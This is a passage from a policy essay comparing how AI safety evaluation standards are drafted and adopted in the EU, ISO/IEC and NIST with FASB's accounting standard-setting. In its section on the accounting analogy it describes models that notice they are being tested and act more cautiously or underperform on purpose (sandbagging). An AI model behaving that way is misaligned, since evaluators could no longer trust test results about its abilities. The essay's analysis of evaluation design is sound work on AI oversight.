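Elicitation can also inflate a score. Testers who keep adjusting their prompts until the model does well on 60 tasks may have found prompts that work only on those tasks. As a rule of thumb, the International Network recommends splitting the data into separate sets, with a few items for exploration, 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for the final score. The size of each set matters more than its share. In the invented example, this split would leave only 12 to 18 tasks for the final score. If the model solved 3 of 15, its score would still be 20%, but the interval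 would run from about 7% to 45%. Testers who want 60 tasks for the final score would need 200 to 300 in all. A standard that required good elicitation without setting a minimum number of final tasks could therefore make results less certain.

A standard has to specify whether a model is tested with its safeguards on or off, because the scores can be very different. Otherwise, a developer could count refusals as evidence of inability. A test with safeguards on measures roughly what an ordinary user could get out of the model, which may refuse some tasks, while a test with safeguards off measures what the model could do for someone who found a way around them. Testing with safeguards off is more relevant for models whose weights anyone can download, because users can often train the refusals away. Under the code, developers must compare the risk with safeguards in place against the risk from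 the fully elicited model, and must give evaluators access to the least protected version where appropriate.

Some test items must stay hidden, because a model that has seen the questions in training can score well without having the ability being tested, and a developer that knows the questions can train a model to answer them. According to PYMNTS, NIST's AITE programme tests models on data they have not seen, starting with large models that handle images and text. Secrecy also keeps questions on dangerous subjects away from people who might learn from them.

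A company can read every FASB rule that applies to its accounts, but a body that writes an evaluation standard can publish only the method and sample tasks. Somebody has to write the hidden test items, store them securely and replace them after a leak, and outsiders can't easily check their quality. A body that only drafts documents could not do this work, so its standard would have to name someone who does.

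### Reporting and retesting

A statement that the model scored 20% leaves out almost every choice in the example. The EU code requires developers to report much more to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. For each relevant evaluation, the developer must describe how it ran and scored the test and elicited the model's capabilities, and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs. The AI Office can ask for more. Random selection stops a developer from picking transcripts in which the model fails harmlessly. But five transcripts will rarely reveal a problem that occurs in one run out of fifty, so the right to ask for more is probably more important than the requirement for random samples.

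Test results also go out of date when the model changes. A developer might train the model further, connect it to a new tool or let it use more computing power on each answer, and any of these could lift the invented model above 25%. The code requires a full assessment before the model goes on the market. Developers must also run lighter tests at "trigger points", which they choose and justify themselves. The code suggests basing these on, for example, elapsed time, the computing power used in training or in answering, or the number of people with access. Developers must reassess their risk-management framework at least once a year after release, and sooner if they have reason to doubt it.

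A standard could require a short test after each type of change on a published list, and a full test if the short one shows a gain above a set size. Developers adjust their models constantly, so a full retest after every change would be unworkable. A yearly retest alone would miss large changes between tests.

### What the existing documents settle

The documents closest to legal force contain the least about testing. An audit against ISO/IEC 42001 examines how an organisation governs its AI work, and the organisation selects many of the controls that apply to it. EN 18286 deals more directly with the product. Naderi, Shahzad and Tirelli (2026), in *EN 18286*, describe its focus as the legal conformity of a defined set of AI systems. It adds requirements for each system, checks during development, monitoring after sale and reports of serious incidents. The three work for BSI, which sells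 certification, but they acknowledge that the standard is neither a risk management system nor a procedure for assessing whether a product conforms.

The October 2025 draft of EN 18286 devotes about one of its 55 pages to verification and validation, according to the contents page reproduced by CEN. The standard requires a developer to have a testing process and keep records, so an auditor can check whether the developer followed its own plan. This is useful because it makes it harder to hide a change of plan after a bad result. But the developer could write "one attempt, compare the score" or "ten attempts, compare the upper bound" into the plan, and either would fit a standard of this kind.

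The draft standard on risk management, prEN 18228, has a longer clause on testing, covering test plans, tests in real-world conditions and test reports. The standard also covers how a provider decides which risks are acceptable. According to the scope of CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), it requires providers to set objective criteria but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". In the example, the developer would choose the 25%.

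The JRC's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 brief from the European Commission's in-house research service, gives a reason for this reticence. It says standards may be unable to prescribe accuracy measures and thresholds for every high-risk system, and should instead define how providers choose suitable ones. This is sensible for a category that includes both exam-marking software and medical devices, but less persuasive for frontier safety evaluations, where a few broadly similar models raise the same few dangers. A common limit for those models would still be hard to justify scientifically, but not because the products vary.

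The set of drafts numbered prEN 18229 has changed. Naderi and colleagues showed two parts in July 2026, the second on accuracy (how often a system is right) and robustness (how well it copes with errors or unusual conditions). Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a list from Luxembourg's standards portal dated the same month, instead has three parts, on logging (the automatic recording of what a system does), transparency and human oversight. The list covers only major projects, so the work on accuracy and robustness may have moved elsewhere. The May draft of the first part, CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, deals only with logging. It requires logs that help identify substantial changes to a system, which could help an inspector see that a retest is due, but it contains no test of a dangerous capability.

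By July 2026, ISO/IEC SC 42 had published 44 standards and had 48 under development, according to Portail Qualité. Several concern test methods, including the robustness of neural networks and the accuracy of systems that process language. The ISO/IEC 42119 series, "Testing of AI", was still under development. None of the listed titles mentions weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. Methods from these standards could still be useful in a safety evaluation, but they don't specify which dangerous tasks to set.

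The most detailed instructions on method are in voluntary guidance. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which presents a draft released in January 2026, divides evaluation into choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. The International Network's guidance builds on that draft. It covers prompts, the number of attempts, private test items, safeguards and statistical uncertainty, and mentions worst-case statistics as an alternative to averages for risk assessment.

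On most of these points, though, the International Network tells evaluators to document and justify their own choices. Its guidance also leaves out much that a safety standard would need: tests of safeguards, of AI agents, of a model's tendencies and of how much it helps human users, as well as the interpretation of results. An evaluator who followed the guidance exactly could therefore report the invented score properly and still not know whether the model had passed.

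NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems*, a draft from August 2026, is even more flexible. It gives organisations a four-stage method for designing assessments around their own objectives. That may suit a hospital choosing software, but if two developers each designed their own assessment, a regulator could not compare the results.

Guidance also needs rewriting before a European regulator could recognize it. The JRC notes that a document containing only recommendations cannot support a presumption of conformity. Turning each "should" into a requirement would mean deciding the questions that the guidance leaves to the evaluator.

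The EU code covers more of the ten choices than any of the other documents. It requires developers to always consider four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Evaluations must be reproducible by other researchers, and the code usually requires outside evaluators too. It treats 20 business days as long enough for most evaluations. The code defines "state of the art" as going beyond best practice, whereas the Commission's request for harmonised standards lets drafters leave out experimental research. This definition would bring in newer ways of finding hidden capabilities, but a court or an official would be less certain what a developer had to do.

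The code still doesn't specify the 25%. Under Measure 4.1, developers define their own measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached, and explain how they will use these tiers to decide whether the risk is acceptable. They must also add a safety margin for problems such as weak elicitation. They choose the size of that margin too, provided that it is "appropriate".

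The code comes closest to setting a common limit when it compares a new model with an older one. A developer may treat a new model as similarly safe if, among other conditions, it scores no higher on relevant light-weight benchmarks than a model that counts as a safe reference. This comparison avoids having to decide how much danger is too much, but it only helps with models that are no more capable than their predecessors.

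Even a fixed limit can shift if a developer's framework has a "marginal-risk" clause, which typically lets the developer judge a model by how much it adds to existing dangers. The developer could then release a model that scored 36% because a rival's model already scored 40%. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026) reports that the code's signatories and the AI Office were still discussing such clauses in July.

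| Document | Procedures | Test methods | Thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Yes, for the organisation | No | No |
| EN 18286 | Yes, with requirements for each AI system | Requires testing; the provider chooses the method | No |
| prEN 18228 (draft) | Yes, for managing risk | Requires test plans and reports | The provider sets its own |
| prEN 18229-1 (draft) | Yes, for logging | No | No |
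| ISO/IEC 42119 series | In development | In development; covers AI testing in general | In development |
| NIST AI 800-2 (draft) and the International Network's guidance | A few, such as keeping logs | Yes, as recommendations for automated tests | No |
| EU code of practice | Yes | Minimum conditions, with much left to the developer | The developer sets its own, with a safety margin |

### Where the accounting analogy strains

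Financial reporting requires judgement too. A bank has to estimate how many of its borrowers will default, and two careful banks with similar loans can reach different figures. FASB wrote rules about bad loans without first having a science for predicting them. So evaluators' need to use judgement is a poor argument against an evaluation standard.

The better argument is that accountants later find out how wrong they were, while evaluators seldom do. Next year's accounts show whether borrowers repaid their loans. But if a developer adds safeguards after a worrying score and no attack follows, nobody can tell whether the safeguards worked or the test exaggerated the danger. Monitoring after release can supply part of the missing evidence, as the AI Office told the code's signatories at the July meeting. It is more useful for assessing common misuse than for assessing the risk of a catastrophe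 that may never happen.

Accountants also have money as a common unit, whereas a score of 20% on one set of hacking tasks may represent far more skill than 20% on another. NIST's outline for a future testing standard says that results often show "tendencies or likelihoods rather than definite measures". The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, co-written by NIST's former chief AI adviser, Elham Tabassi, says: "There is no settled science of frontier assessment." It cites saturated benchmarks, unreported uncertainty and certificates that describe a system as it was on one day. It still supports creating a US oversight body, and treats these problems as requirements for the body's design.

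The most serious difference is that a model may behave differently during a test, whereas a ledger, even a falsified one, does not change when an auditor opens it. A model that picks up signs of a test may act more cautiously than it would in use, or perform below its ability (sandbagging). The International Network tells evaluators to report any case in which a model mentions that it is being tested. It adds that the absence of such a mention does not show that the model is unaware of the test, and that measuring unexpressed awareness is still an open research problem.

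This undermines even the strict version of the invented rule. The interval of 12% to 32% accounts for chance in the choice of tasks, but not for a model that held back or testers who wrote poor prompts. The model's true ability could be 50%, and more tasks of the same kind would not reveal it. A standard can require testers to read transcripts, train the model further to draw out hidden skills and leave a margin below the limit, though nobody yet knows how wide that margin should be.

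### Method and disclosure first

Supporters of a standard can reply that it can set rules on method and disclosure before people agree on thresholds. FASB's standards govern how a company measures and reports its debts, but they do not define how much debt is too much. Lenders decide that for themselves, and bank regulators set minimum capital levels using figures produced under the accounting rules. An AI standard setter could define how to measure a model's hacking ability and leave the limit to a public authority. A private committee would then not be deciding how much danger to accept, which is partly a question of values.

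NIST is working in roughly this order. Its "zero drafts" are preliminary texts that it plans to hand to standards bodies. The first, on public documentation for AI, came out in July, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026). NIST says the companion draft on testing will offer a general framework in which organisations define their own requirements.

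A first evaluation standard would have to be stricter than that to be of much use. For the invented model, it could require ten attempts at every task, with the safeguards on and again with them off, and results with intervals after one attempt and after ten. It could also require a description of the elicitation effort and a random sample of transcripts. None of this requires agreement on 25%. After a year or two, a regulator would have comparable figures from several developers and could set a limit with some idea of which models would exceed it.

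Disclosure alone would leave the release decision with the developer in the meantime, which could be long. A committee that chose a method with one attempt rather than ten would also settle much of the outcome before any authority set a threshold, so developers have good reason to care about the method. Thresholds can be modestly useful early on if crossing one leads to more testing rather than straight to a ban. The JRC has proposed a version of this for general-purpose models that combines capability triggers with safety benchmarks and reserves the more expensive tests for some models. The hypothetical model, whose interval straddles 25%, could then face another 230 tasks before anyone decided on its release.

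## Who drafts the standards and who votes on them

An AI evaluation standard has to specify details such as whether a test allows one attempt at each task or ten. If FASB wrote the standard, its seven salaried members would debate the question in public, and a vote of four could decide it. In Europe, experts sent by national standards bodies would negotiate the wording, and countries would then vote on the whole document. At NIST, agency staff would decide after reading the submitted comments.

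### A small board of paid members

The United States first relied on volunteers to write accounting standards. From 1959, members of the Accounting Principles Board wrote them while keeping their jobs in accounting firms and industry. A partner in an accounting firm could therefore vote on a rule that would cut a client's profits. Critics doubted the board's independence and disliked its reliance on part-time members, according to the encyclopedia entry *Financial Accounting Standards Board*.

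The accountants' professional institute commissioned the Wheat Report, which appeared in March 1972 and proposed a new foundation, separate from every existing professional body, with nine trustees. The trustees would mainly appoint the members of a new standards board and raise its money, according to the Financial Accounting Foundation's *From the President's Desk*. That board, FASB, opened the next year largely on this plan. The SEC Historical Society reports that the foundation later grew to between 14 and 18 trustees, most of them from outside public accounting.

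FASB's seven full-time members give up their previous jobs. According to Thomson Reuters' *FASB chair hopefuls face a conflicts test tougher than Congress*, the foundation also restricts their investments, so that the rules they write do not affect their own finances, and monitors them throughout their terms. An AI board would need stricter limits than these, because many of the people who know how to test frontier models hold shares or options in the companies that build them.

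Once FASB takes up a topic, its staff research the options and the board debates them in open meetings. If a majority agrees, the board publishes an exposure draft, a full proposed standard with the reasons for it. Anyone can send a comment letter, and FASB posts the letters online. The board then debates the text again, usually changes it, and votes. Members who disagree can have their dissent printed with the standard.

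Four votes are enough today, but at times the trustees have required five, which lets three members keep the old standard in place. In February 2008 the trustees also voted to shrink the board from seven members to five and to let the chair set the agenda, as IAS Plus' *FASB trustees approve major structural changes* (2008) reported. They restored the two seats in 2011. A law that recognizes a standard setter could fix the number of members and the majority they need, so that trustees could not change either under pressure.

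### How the international accounting board changed

Professional accounting bodies from several countries founded the International Accounting Standards Committee in London in 1973. In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, Gadinis (2026), a Berkeley law professor who wants a similar standard setter for AI, writes that the committee was a "club" for its first 25 years. Gadinis says the SEC refused to recognize the committee's standards unless the committee reformed.

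In 1998 the committee's own working party suggested that a small technical group draft standards and a larger board of national representatives approve them. The structure that took effect in 2001 instead gave both jobs to one board of 14 experts. A foundation paid their salaries, and twelve of them left their firms and worked full-time.

This made the standards board more independent of accounting firms and companies, but governments that required its standards had little say over who ran it. In 2009 the foundation therefore accepted a monitoring board of public authorities, including the SEC and the European Commission. The monitoring board approves the foundation's trustees, who appoint the standards board, although Gadinis describes its power as a veto over who sits on the standards board itself. Regulators can keep out trustees they distrust, but they cannot use this power to rewrite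 a standard or remove the person who drafted it.

The SEC's refusal is a useful precedent for AI regulators. A regulator has the most influence over a private body's constitution before recognizing the body's standards, because once companies depend on those standards, a threat to withdraw recognition is less credible.

### Experts and countries in JTC 21

JTC 21, the joint European committee for AI standards, leaves the drafting to working groups. National standards bodies appoint most of the experts in these groups. Under CEN-CENELEC's *Internal Regulations Part 2* (2026), the experts serve "in a personal capacity", though their employers usually pay for their time. In the committee above the working groups, each country has one delegation and should send no more than three delegates to a meeting. A delegation must present a national view that takes account of all the interests affected,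 so much of the bargaining happens in the national committees that follow JTC 21's work.

In September 2025 the committee's secretariat reported that organisations from more than 20 countries were taking part and that many of the experts had never drafted a standard. The secretariat had set up a task group to help under-represented participants join. Its slides are included in the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025).

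The public enquiry begins when the committee's chair judges that a draft has consensus. It lasts 12 weeks, or 16 if a national body asks for more time beforehand. Under CEN-CENELEC's *Internal Regulations Part 1* (2024), national bodies must let all interested parties read the draft for free and comment on it. The national bodies also vote on the draft during the enquiry. The committee must decide what to do about every comment, but it can delegate this to the experts who wrote the draft.

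National bodies then hold a formal vote on the final text, unless the committee is allowed to skip this step. They have eight weeks to vote yes or no, must give reasons for a no, and cannot make a yes conditional on changes.

The threshold depends on which of the two parent organisations leads the project. When CEN leads, as it appears to have done for the quality management standard EN 18286, a text needs 55% of the votes cast, and the countries in favour must have at least 65% of the total population of the voting countries. When CENELEC leads, a text needs a simple majority and 71% of the weighted votes, with weights from 29 for the largest countries to 3 for Iceland and Malta. Neither organisation counts abstentions.

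For standards that the Commission has requested, the two organisations count the votes twice, once for all 34 member countries and once for the 29 in the European Economic Area (EEA), namely the EU members plus Norway and Iceland. Under CEN-CENELEC's *Voting policy*, approval by the EEA countries is enough. If they reject a text that the full membership supports, national delegates discuss it again, and the EEA countries decide if there is still no consensus. Türkiye and the United Kingdom, two of the three most populous members, are outside the EEA, so their votes can at most help send a rejected text back for discussion.

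Under CEN's rule, no country can block a standard alone if all 29 EEA countries vote. On the 2026 population figures, Germany and France together have about 33% of the EEA population, slightly too little to block a standard. With Austria, they have 35.3%, which is enough. The 14 smallest countries have less than a tenth of the population but can also block a standard together, because 14 votes against would bring the share of votes in favour below 55%.

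Companies have no vote in this system. A developer that wants to remove a requirement has to persuade either the experts in a working group or several national bodies, and it can try both. A multinational can join the national committee in every country where it has staff, an option a small charity usually lacks.

Consumer, environmental and trade union organisations also have a recognised role at European level but no vote. The main ones are ANEC for consumers, ECOS for the environment and the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC). They can send observers to the committee and experts to its working groups. Since 2017 they have also been able to file a formal Opinion on a draft. According to CEN-CENELEC, an Opinion "does not affect the outcome of the vote", but the technical boards that supervise the committees see a register of Opinions at each meeting.

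These organisations therefore have to do most of their persuading while the experts are still drafting. CEN-CENELEC reports that ANEC worked on EN 18286 from the beginning and argued for clearer consumer protection. A national consumer group or union can also join its country's committee and try to influence the national vote, if it can spare someone. For 2026, CEN-CENELEC planned to make sure these organisations' experts are appointed to committees in time to contribute, which suggests that late appointments have been a problem.

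### One country, one vote in SC 42

SC 42, the international subcommittee on AI, does not weight votes by population, so Luxembourg's vote counts as much as China's. Until recently, its parent committee had its own supplement to the general procedures. ISO/IEC (2026) replaced that supplement with a single set of rules for all ISO and IEC technical work.

A project starts with a proposal, usually from a national standards body or another committee. The proposer nominates a project leader and must try to supply a first working draft, or at least an outline. This gives the proposer an advantage, because later participants have to argue for changes to an existing text. A developer that supplies a national body with both the draft and the project leader can decide what the draft treats as normal. The proposal needs support from two-thirds of the participating countries that vote. In a committee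 the size of SC 42, at least five of them must also offer experts.

A working group then develops the text until its experts agree. National bodies have at least eight weeks to comment on this committee draft, and the committee can circulate further drafts until the chair finds consensus. All national members of ISO and IEC can then vote in a 12-week enquiry and again in a six-week vote on the final draft. According to ISO, participating countries must vote in the enquiry.

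At both votes, a draft passes if at least two-thirds of the votes from participating countries are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. A vote against counts only if the country gives technical reasons.

The limit on negative votes can be the harder condition to meet. Suppose only 30 participating countries vote. Ten votes against would leave exactly two-thirds in favour, but eight are already more than a quarter of the total, so eight countries can block the draft. Countries that did not work on the draft can help it pass, because if ten of them also vote yes, blocking it takes eleven votes instead of eight.

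Outsiders see very little of the bargaining. ISO and IEC bar journalists from all meetings and forbid participants to comment publicly on others' positions. Secretaries may record a meeting to help write the minutes if nobody objects, but they must destroy the recording once the minutes are approved. Confidentiality lets an engineer concede a point without embarrassing an employer, but it also prevents researchers from finding out who asked to weaken a test.

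### Agency staff at NIST

At NIST, public employees write the text and no committee votes on it. They often begin with a request for information, then publish a draft, collect comments and revise the draft, sometimes more than once. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, released in January 2023, took about 18 months to develop and drew on contributions from more than 240 organisations. The staff could accept or reject any contribution.

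No company can formally block a NIST text, but NIST depends on companies in other ways. CAISI, its AI centre, is the government's main point of contact for developers and tests their models under voluntary agreements, so a developer that dislikes a draft can give it less access. The administration can also order changes directly, because NIST is part of the Commerce Department.

NIST cannot turn its guidance into a consensus standard by itself. Through its "zero drafts" project, which began as a pilot in 2025, it is trying to influence private committees from the start. Staff gather written suggestions, publish an outline and then write a full text before handing it to a standards body. People who cannot attend two years of committee meetings can send comments while NIST still controls the document.

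Once NIST hands a zero draft to a standards body, it has no special power over the text. If the American national body proposed the draft to SC 42, two-thirds of the participating countries that voted would have to support the project. Their experts could then rewrite every clause, for example by turning a requirement for ten attempts into advice to consider repeated attempts. NIST staff may join the work, but under US policy federal employees on such committees are supposed to participate on an equal footing with everyone else.

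### Blocking, appealing and watching

The right to appeal is usually narrow. In JTC 21, a national body or partner organisation can challenge a decision within three months, but only for breaking the standards organisations' own rules. For instance, ANEC could complain that the committee had ignored its comments, but not that a test was too easy. Work normally continues during the appeal unless the complainant can show a serious risk to people, the environment or fair competition.

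ISO and IEC accept broader complaints, including that a decision is against the interests of safety or health, but only from participating countries. An appeal against a draft must also involve a question of principle or a threat to the organisations' reputation, so a government worried about a weak test would have to present its complaint on one of those grounds.

| Standard setter | Who controls the first draft | Who can block | Who can appeal | What the public can see |
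|---|---|---|---|---|
| FASB | Its staff, under the board's direction | Four of the seven members; the SEC | Nobody on content, though the trustees hear complaints about procedure | Board meetings, exposure drafts, comment letters and dissents |
| JTC 21 (CEN's count) | Experts in a working group, who start from international work where it is suitable | EEA countries with more than 35% of the population voting, or more than 45% of the votes; the Commission can refuse to cite the result | National bodies and partner organisations, for breaches of the rules | The enquiry draft, but not working documents |
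| SC 42 | The proposer and project leader, then a working group | More than a third of the participating countries voting, or more than a quarter of all votes | Participating countries | Enquiry drafts, through national bodies; no access to meetings |
| NIST | Its staff | NIST's leadership and the administration | Nobody on policy choices; people can ask NIST to correct factual errors | Drafts and usually the comments on them |

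Proving capture takes evidence of who asked for a change and who objected, so these differences determine whether anyone could prove it. FASB's comment letters and public debates supply much of that evidence. Outsiders can compare JTC 21's enquiry draft with the published standard, but they usually cannot see why the experts changed the draft, because CEN and CENELEC tell participants not to share working documents. A lack of proven capture in European or international standards is therefore weak evidence that none occurred.

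### What consensus does to a text

The European and international organisations define consensus as general agreement without "sustained opposition to substantial issues by any important part of the concerned interests". The chair decides whether the opposition comes from an important enough group. ISO/IEC add that such opposition is not a veto. The chair must hear the objectors and try to satisfy them, but can then record the objection and move on.

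A large company can still have something close to a veto over a single clause. In a hypothetical working group, most experts want the standard to require ten attempts at every hacking task, but experts from two big developers say that one is enough and that ten would cost too much. The convenor, who has a deadline, can hold three more meetings or propose that the developer "shall determine and document an appropriate number of attempts". Everyone can accept this apparent compromise, but in practice it gives the two developers what they wanted, because they will choose the number.

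Consensus rules favor whoever benefits when a standard leaves a matter open. Manufacturers of electrical plugs have a reason to agree on dimensions, because otherwise their products won't fit together. In a safety evaluation, however, a missing number usually leaves the choice to the company being tested. The European AI drafts, for example, let developers set their own test methods and acceptable risk levels. Bargaining under consensus rules would make such gaps likely, but these may have another cause, since one standard has to cover very different products.

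A board that votes can put a specific number, such as ten, in a standard even if three members object. The dissenting members then publish their reasons, so readers can see that the number was disputed.

Defenders of consensus reply that it brings in people who run evaluations every week and know which instructions a tester can't follow, and that companies are more willing to use a standard they helped write. JTC 21's secretariat told EU governments that including different views took time but was crucial to quality. The rules can also protect weaker participants. A consumer organisation without a vote can keep objecting, and the chair has to consider whether the organisation represents an important interest.

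The argument about expertise is the weaker of the two. FASB gets technical advice from its staff, comment letters and advisory groups without giving companies a vote, and an AI board could do the same if it could pay enough to hire people who understand the advice. The argument about adoption is stronger when a standard is voluntary, because a strict standard protects nobody if companies don't use it. If a law makes the standard compulsory, companies have to follow it whether or not they helped to write it, so there is much less reason to soften it to win their support.

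On a small board, four people can share the same mistaken view, and a company that wants a friendlier board only has to influence the few trustees who appoint it. An AI standard setter on FASB's model would depend heavily on who chose its trustees.

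## Whether standards can keep pace with AI models

Consultation takes time whether a small board or a large committee drafts a standard, and AI models keep improving in the meantime. When EN 18286, the AI Act's quality management standard, went out for public enquiry in October 2025, no model had beaten even the small, weakly defended network that the UK AI Security Institute uses to test hacking ability. A model first did so in April 2026, after the enquiry had closed but before the approval vote in June. The European Commission's citation of the standard took effect in October. Seven weeks later, the institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) that two OpenAI models had compromised its hardest simulated company network, unaided, in every completed run.

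The institute ran the test with the models' safeguards off and nobody defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra starting access. A real company might have stopped them. But the network was hardened and had no planted weakness. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168, and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded.

Scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of reasoning across many academic subjects, have risen almost as abruptly. Phan and colleagues' *Humanity's Last Exam* (January 2025), which introduced the test, reported a best score of 8%. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) gives 74.2% for Fable 5.2 with tools, which probably account for some of the gain. The exam's makers also issued a refined version with 1,000 questions, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% on it in October 2026, according to the testing company Artificial Analysis.

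A benchmark is saturated when the best models score too close to the maximum to be distinguished. It can still show that a model has crossed a threshold. If a standard requires extra safeguards for any model that solves more than 25% of a set of hacking tasks, a model that solves 58 out of 60 is clearly over the limit. But the test can't show whether the next model is even more dangerous. The developer also can no longer argue that its model is safe because it solves too few of the tasks, and has to show that its safeguards work. The standard therefore needs a test of the safeguards, not harder hacking tasks.

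### How the AI Act standards fell behind

In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to adopt the AI standards by April 2025. The EU published the final Act only in July 2024, which left JTC 21 nine months to match its texts to the law. In April 2025 Euronews (2025) reported that the standards, by then scheduled for August, would not be ready until 2026. The Commission issued a new request in the second quarter of 2025 and moved the deadline to August 2026, according to slides that JTC 21's secretariat prepared for the Council of the EU. The Act's obligations for high-risk systems were due to start that month. Since the Commission still had to assess and cite each standard, one finished at the deadline would not have been ready to use when the obligations began.

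The technical boards of CEN and CENELEC then changed the procedure in October 2025, as CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes. A small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would receive these texts "for information and final comments" before the public enquiry. If the enquiry went well, CEN and CENELEC could publish a standard without a formal vote and leave the comments for the next version. Even with these changes, the boards aimed to have the standards available by the fourth quarter of 2026, after the Commission's deadline.

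CEN and CENELEC called the measures exceptional and temporary, and said they had consulted the organisations that represent consumers, workers, small businesses and environmental groups. National bodies still vote during the enquiry. But if an objector finds a real fault at that stage, the standard may still be published without a correction. JTC 21 promised to begin the next version immediately after publication but gave no date for finishing it. If the Commission cites the faulty version, companies can rely on it until a better one replaces it.

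The shortcut also saves less time than it seems to. EN 18286 apparently went to a vote anyway, and that vote ended 20 weeks after the enquiry did. The shortcut could therefore save a similar draft at most about 20 weeks of a roughly three-year project.

The European Parliament and Council postponed the AI Act's high-risk obligations through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, which came into force six days before those obligations were due to begin. Its introductory recitals cite late standards and delays in setting up national authorities as reasons. For the uses listed in Annex III of the AI Act, such as recruitment software, the obligations now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices, they start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

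The deferral also has a permanent effect. The high-risk rules will apply to systems already on the market at the start date only if their design later changes significantly. A company that first sells a recruitment tool in November 2027 can therefore keep selling the same design to private employers indefinitely without complying. Tools meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

The Commission's original proposal, from November 2025, would have started the obligations a set time after the Commission confirmed that standards or other support were available, and no later than the 2027 and 2028 dates. Legislators wisely chose fixed dates instead. Companies that must obey a law gain from its postponement, and some of them help write the standards, so making the law wait for the standards gives them a reason to draft slowly. Postponing the law after the standards are late creates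 some of the same incentive.

### Competing explanations

The European Commission replied to the European Ombudsman in February 2026 that it was concerned about the delay and had urged CEN and CENELEC to act. Its officials had reviewed the drafts in February 2025 and found problems with the level of technical detail, the scope of the standards and how they fitted together. The Commission's Joint Research Centre had noticed in 2024 that the committee was struggling to agree on which new standards to write and what each should cover.

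JTC 21's secretariat gave national governments different reasons for the delay. It said that the standards were complex and the first of their kind, that building consensus took time, and that many of the experts were new to drafting. Adam Leon Smith, who writes a newsletter on AI standards, adds that the Commission wanted standards in areas with no existing state of the art. He also points out that European standards for other products have been late, including a revision of the cement standard that took more than a decade.

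CEN and CENELEC blame the Commission for much of the time it generally takes to produce a harmonised standard. Their paper *Unlocking Europe's Prosperity*, written after a parliamentary debate in March 2026, breaks down that time using 2024 figures. The Commission took an average of 1.7 years to prepare and adopt a request for a standard. Drafting took 3.1 years for a standard written in Europe and 4.4 years for one based on ISO or IEC work. Submission and citation took another 1.2 years. The Commission's evaluation puts the average for the whole process at 6.1 years.

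CEN and CENELEC say they account for about half of this time. That is roughly right for standards written in Europe, but their share is closer to two-thirds for standards based on international work. They reply that the outside consultants who check drafts for the Commission lengthen the drafting stage. They add that European standards without a legal role take only 2.6 or 2.7 years to draft. This comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because a standard that has to match a law may be harder to write. The consultants also explain little of the time spent drafting the AI standards, because the Commission decided to assess those with its own staff.

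EN 18286 took no longer than these averages. According to CEN's catalogue, its approval vote ended in June 2026, 3.1 years after the first request, which is the average drafting time for a harmonised standard written in Europe. The Commission then cited it less than three months after publication, compared with an average of 0.7 years for citations in 2026. The original deadline had allowed 23 months. The Commission seems to have set a date that the system had little chance of meeting, and legislators then built the Act's timetable around it.

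Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, blames the Act itself, which she thinks demands too much of high-risk systems. She considers the amendments mostly cosmetic and thinks the deferral only postpones the problem. Better standards would not resolve her objection. But even with the deferral, JTC 21 still has to do the hardest part of the drafting, which is to agree on matters that have no settled method. A committee writing the first standard for frontier safety evaluations would face the same problem.

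### How long other documents take

ISO estimates that an international standard generally takes about three years from proposal to publication. FASB's projects vary widely in length. FASB began work on its current revenue rule with the international accounting board in 2002 and issued it in May 2014. Listed companies had to apply it from 2018. FASB's rule on how companies value crypto-assets such as bitcoin took only 19 months, from May 2022 to December 2023. FASB issued both rules, so the crypto rule's narrower scope probably explains much of the difference.

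NIST has been quicker, taking about 18 months to produce its AI Risk Management Framework. It finished its profile for generative AI in nine months because a presidential order set a deadline of 270 days. NIST did not have to win a vote on either document, and following them is voluntary.

| Document | Time taken | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Harmonised standard written in Europe | 3.1 years | Average drafting time; the request and citation add about 3 years |
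| Harmonised standard based on ISO or IEC work | 4.4 years | Average drafting time; the request and citation add about 3 years |
| Other European standards | 2.6 to 2.7 years | Average drafting time |
| ISO standard | About 3 years | Proposal to publication |
| FASB's revenue rule | 12 years | Start of project to publication |
| FASB's crypto-asset rule | 19 months | Start of project to publication |
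| NIST's AI Risk Management Framework | 18 months | Start of work to release |
| NIST's generative AI profile | 9 months | Presidential order to release |

European committees can also issue a technical specification, a less formal document that saves at least 12 weeks by skipping the public enquiry. CEN-CENELEC's published averages don't include a separate figure for these documents. A technical specification brings no presumption of conformity under the AI Act.

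Even NIST's nine months is longer than the roughly eight months between the first success on the UK institute's small network and the report on its hardest one. The European process takes much longer. At the average pace, if the Commission started preparing a request for a safety evaluation standard in January 2027, companies could expect to start relying on the standard in early 2033.

In October 2026 the Commission proposed replacing the EU's standardisation law. The proposal aims to cut the average time for setting a standard from six years to four, according to *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (The Brussels Times, 2026). The Commission would set clearer deadlines, let companies use interim documents to support conformity, and accept contributions from other standards organisations. In *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, Adach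 (2026) welcomes the plan on behalf of OpenForum Europe, a group that promotes open technology, and says the present system has adapted poorly to software. If the reform fully succeeds, the safety evaluation standard in the example would arrive in early 2031.

### Stable rules and replaceable tests

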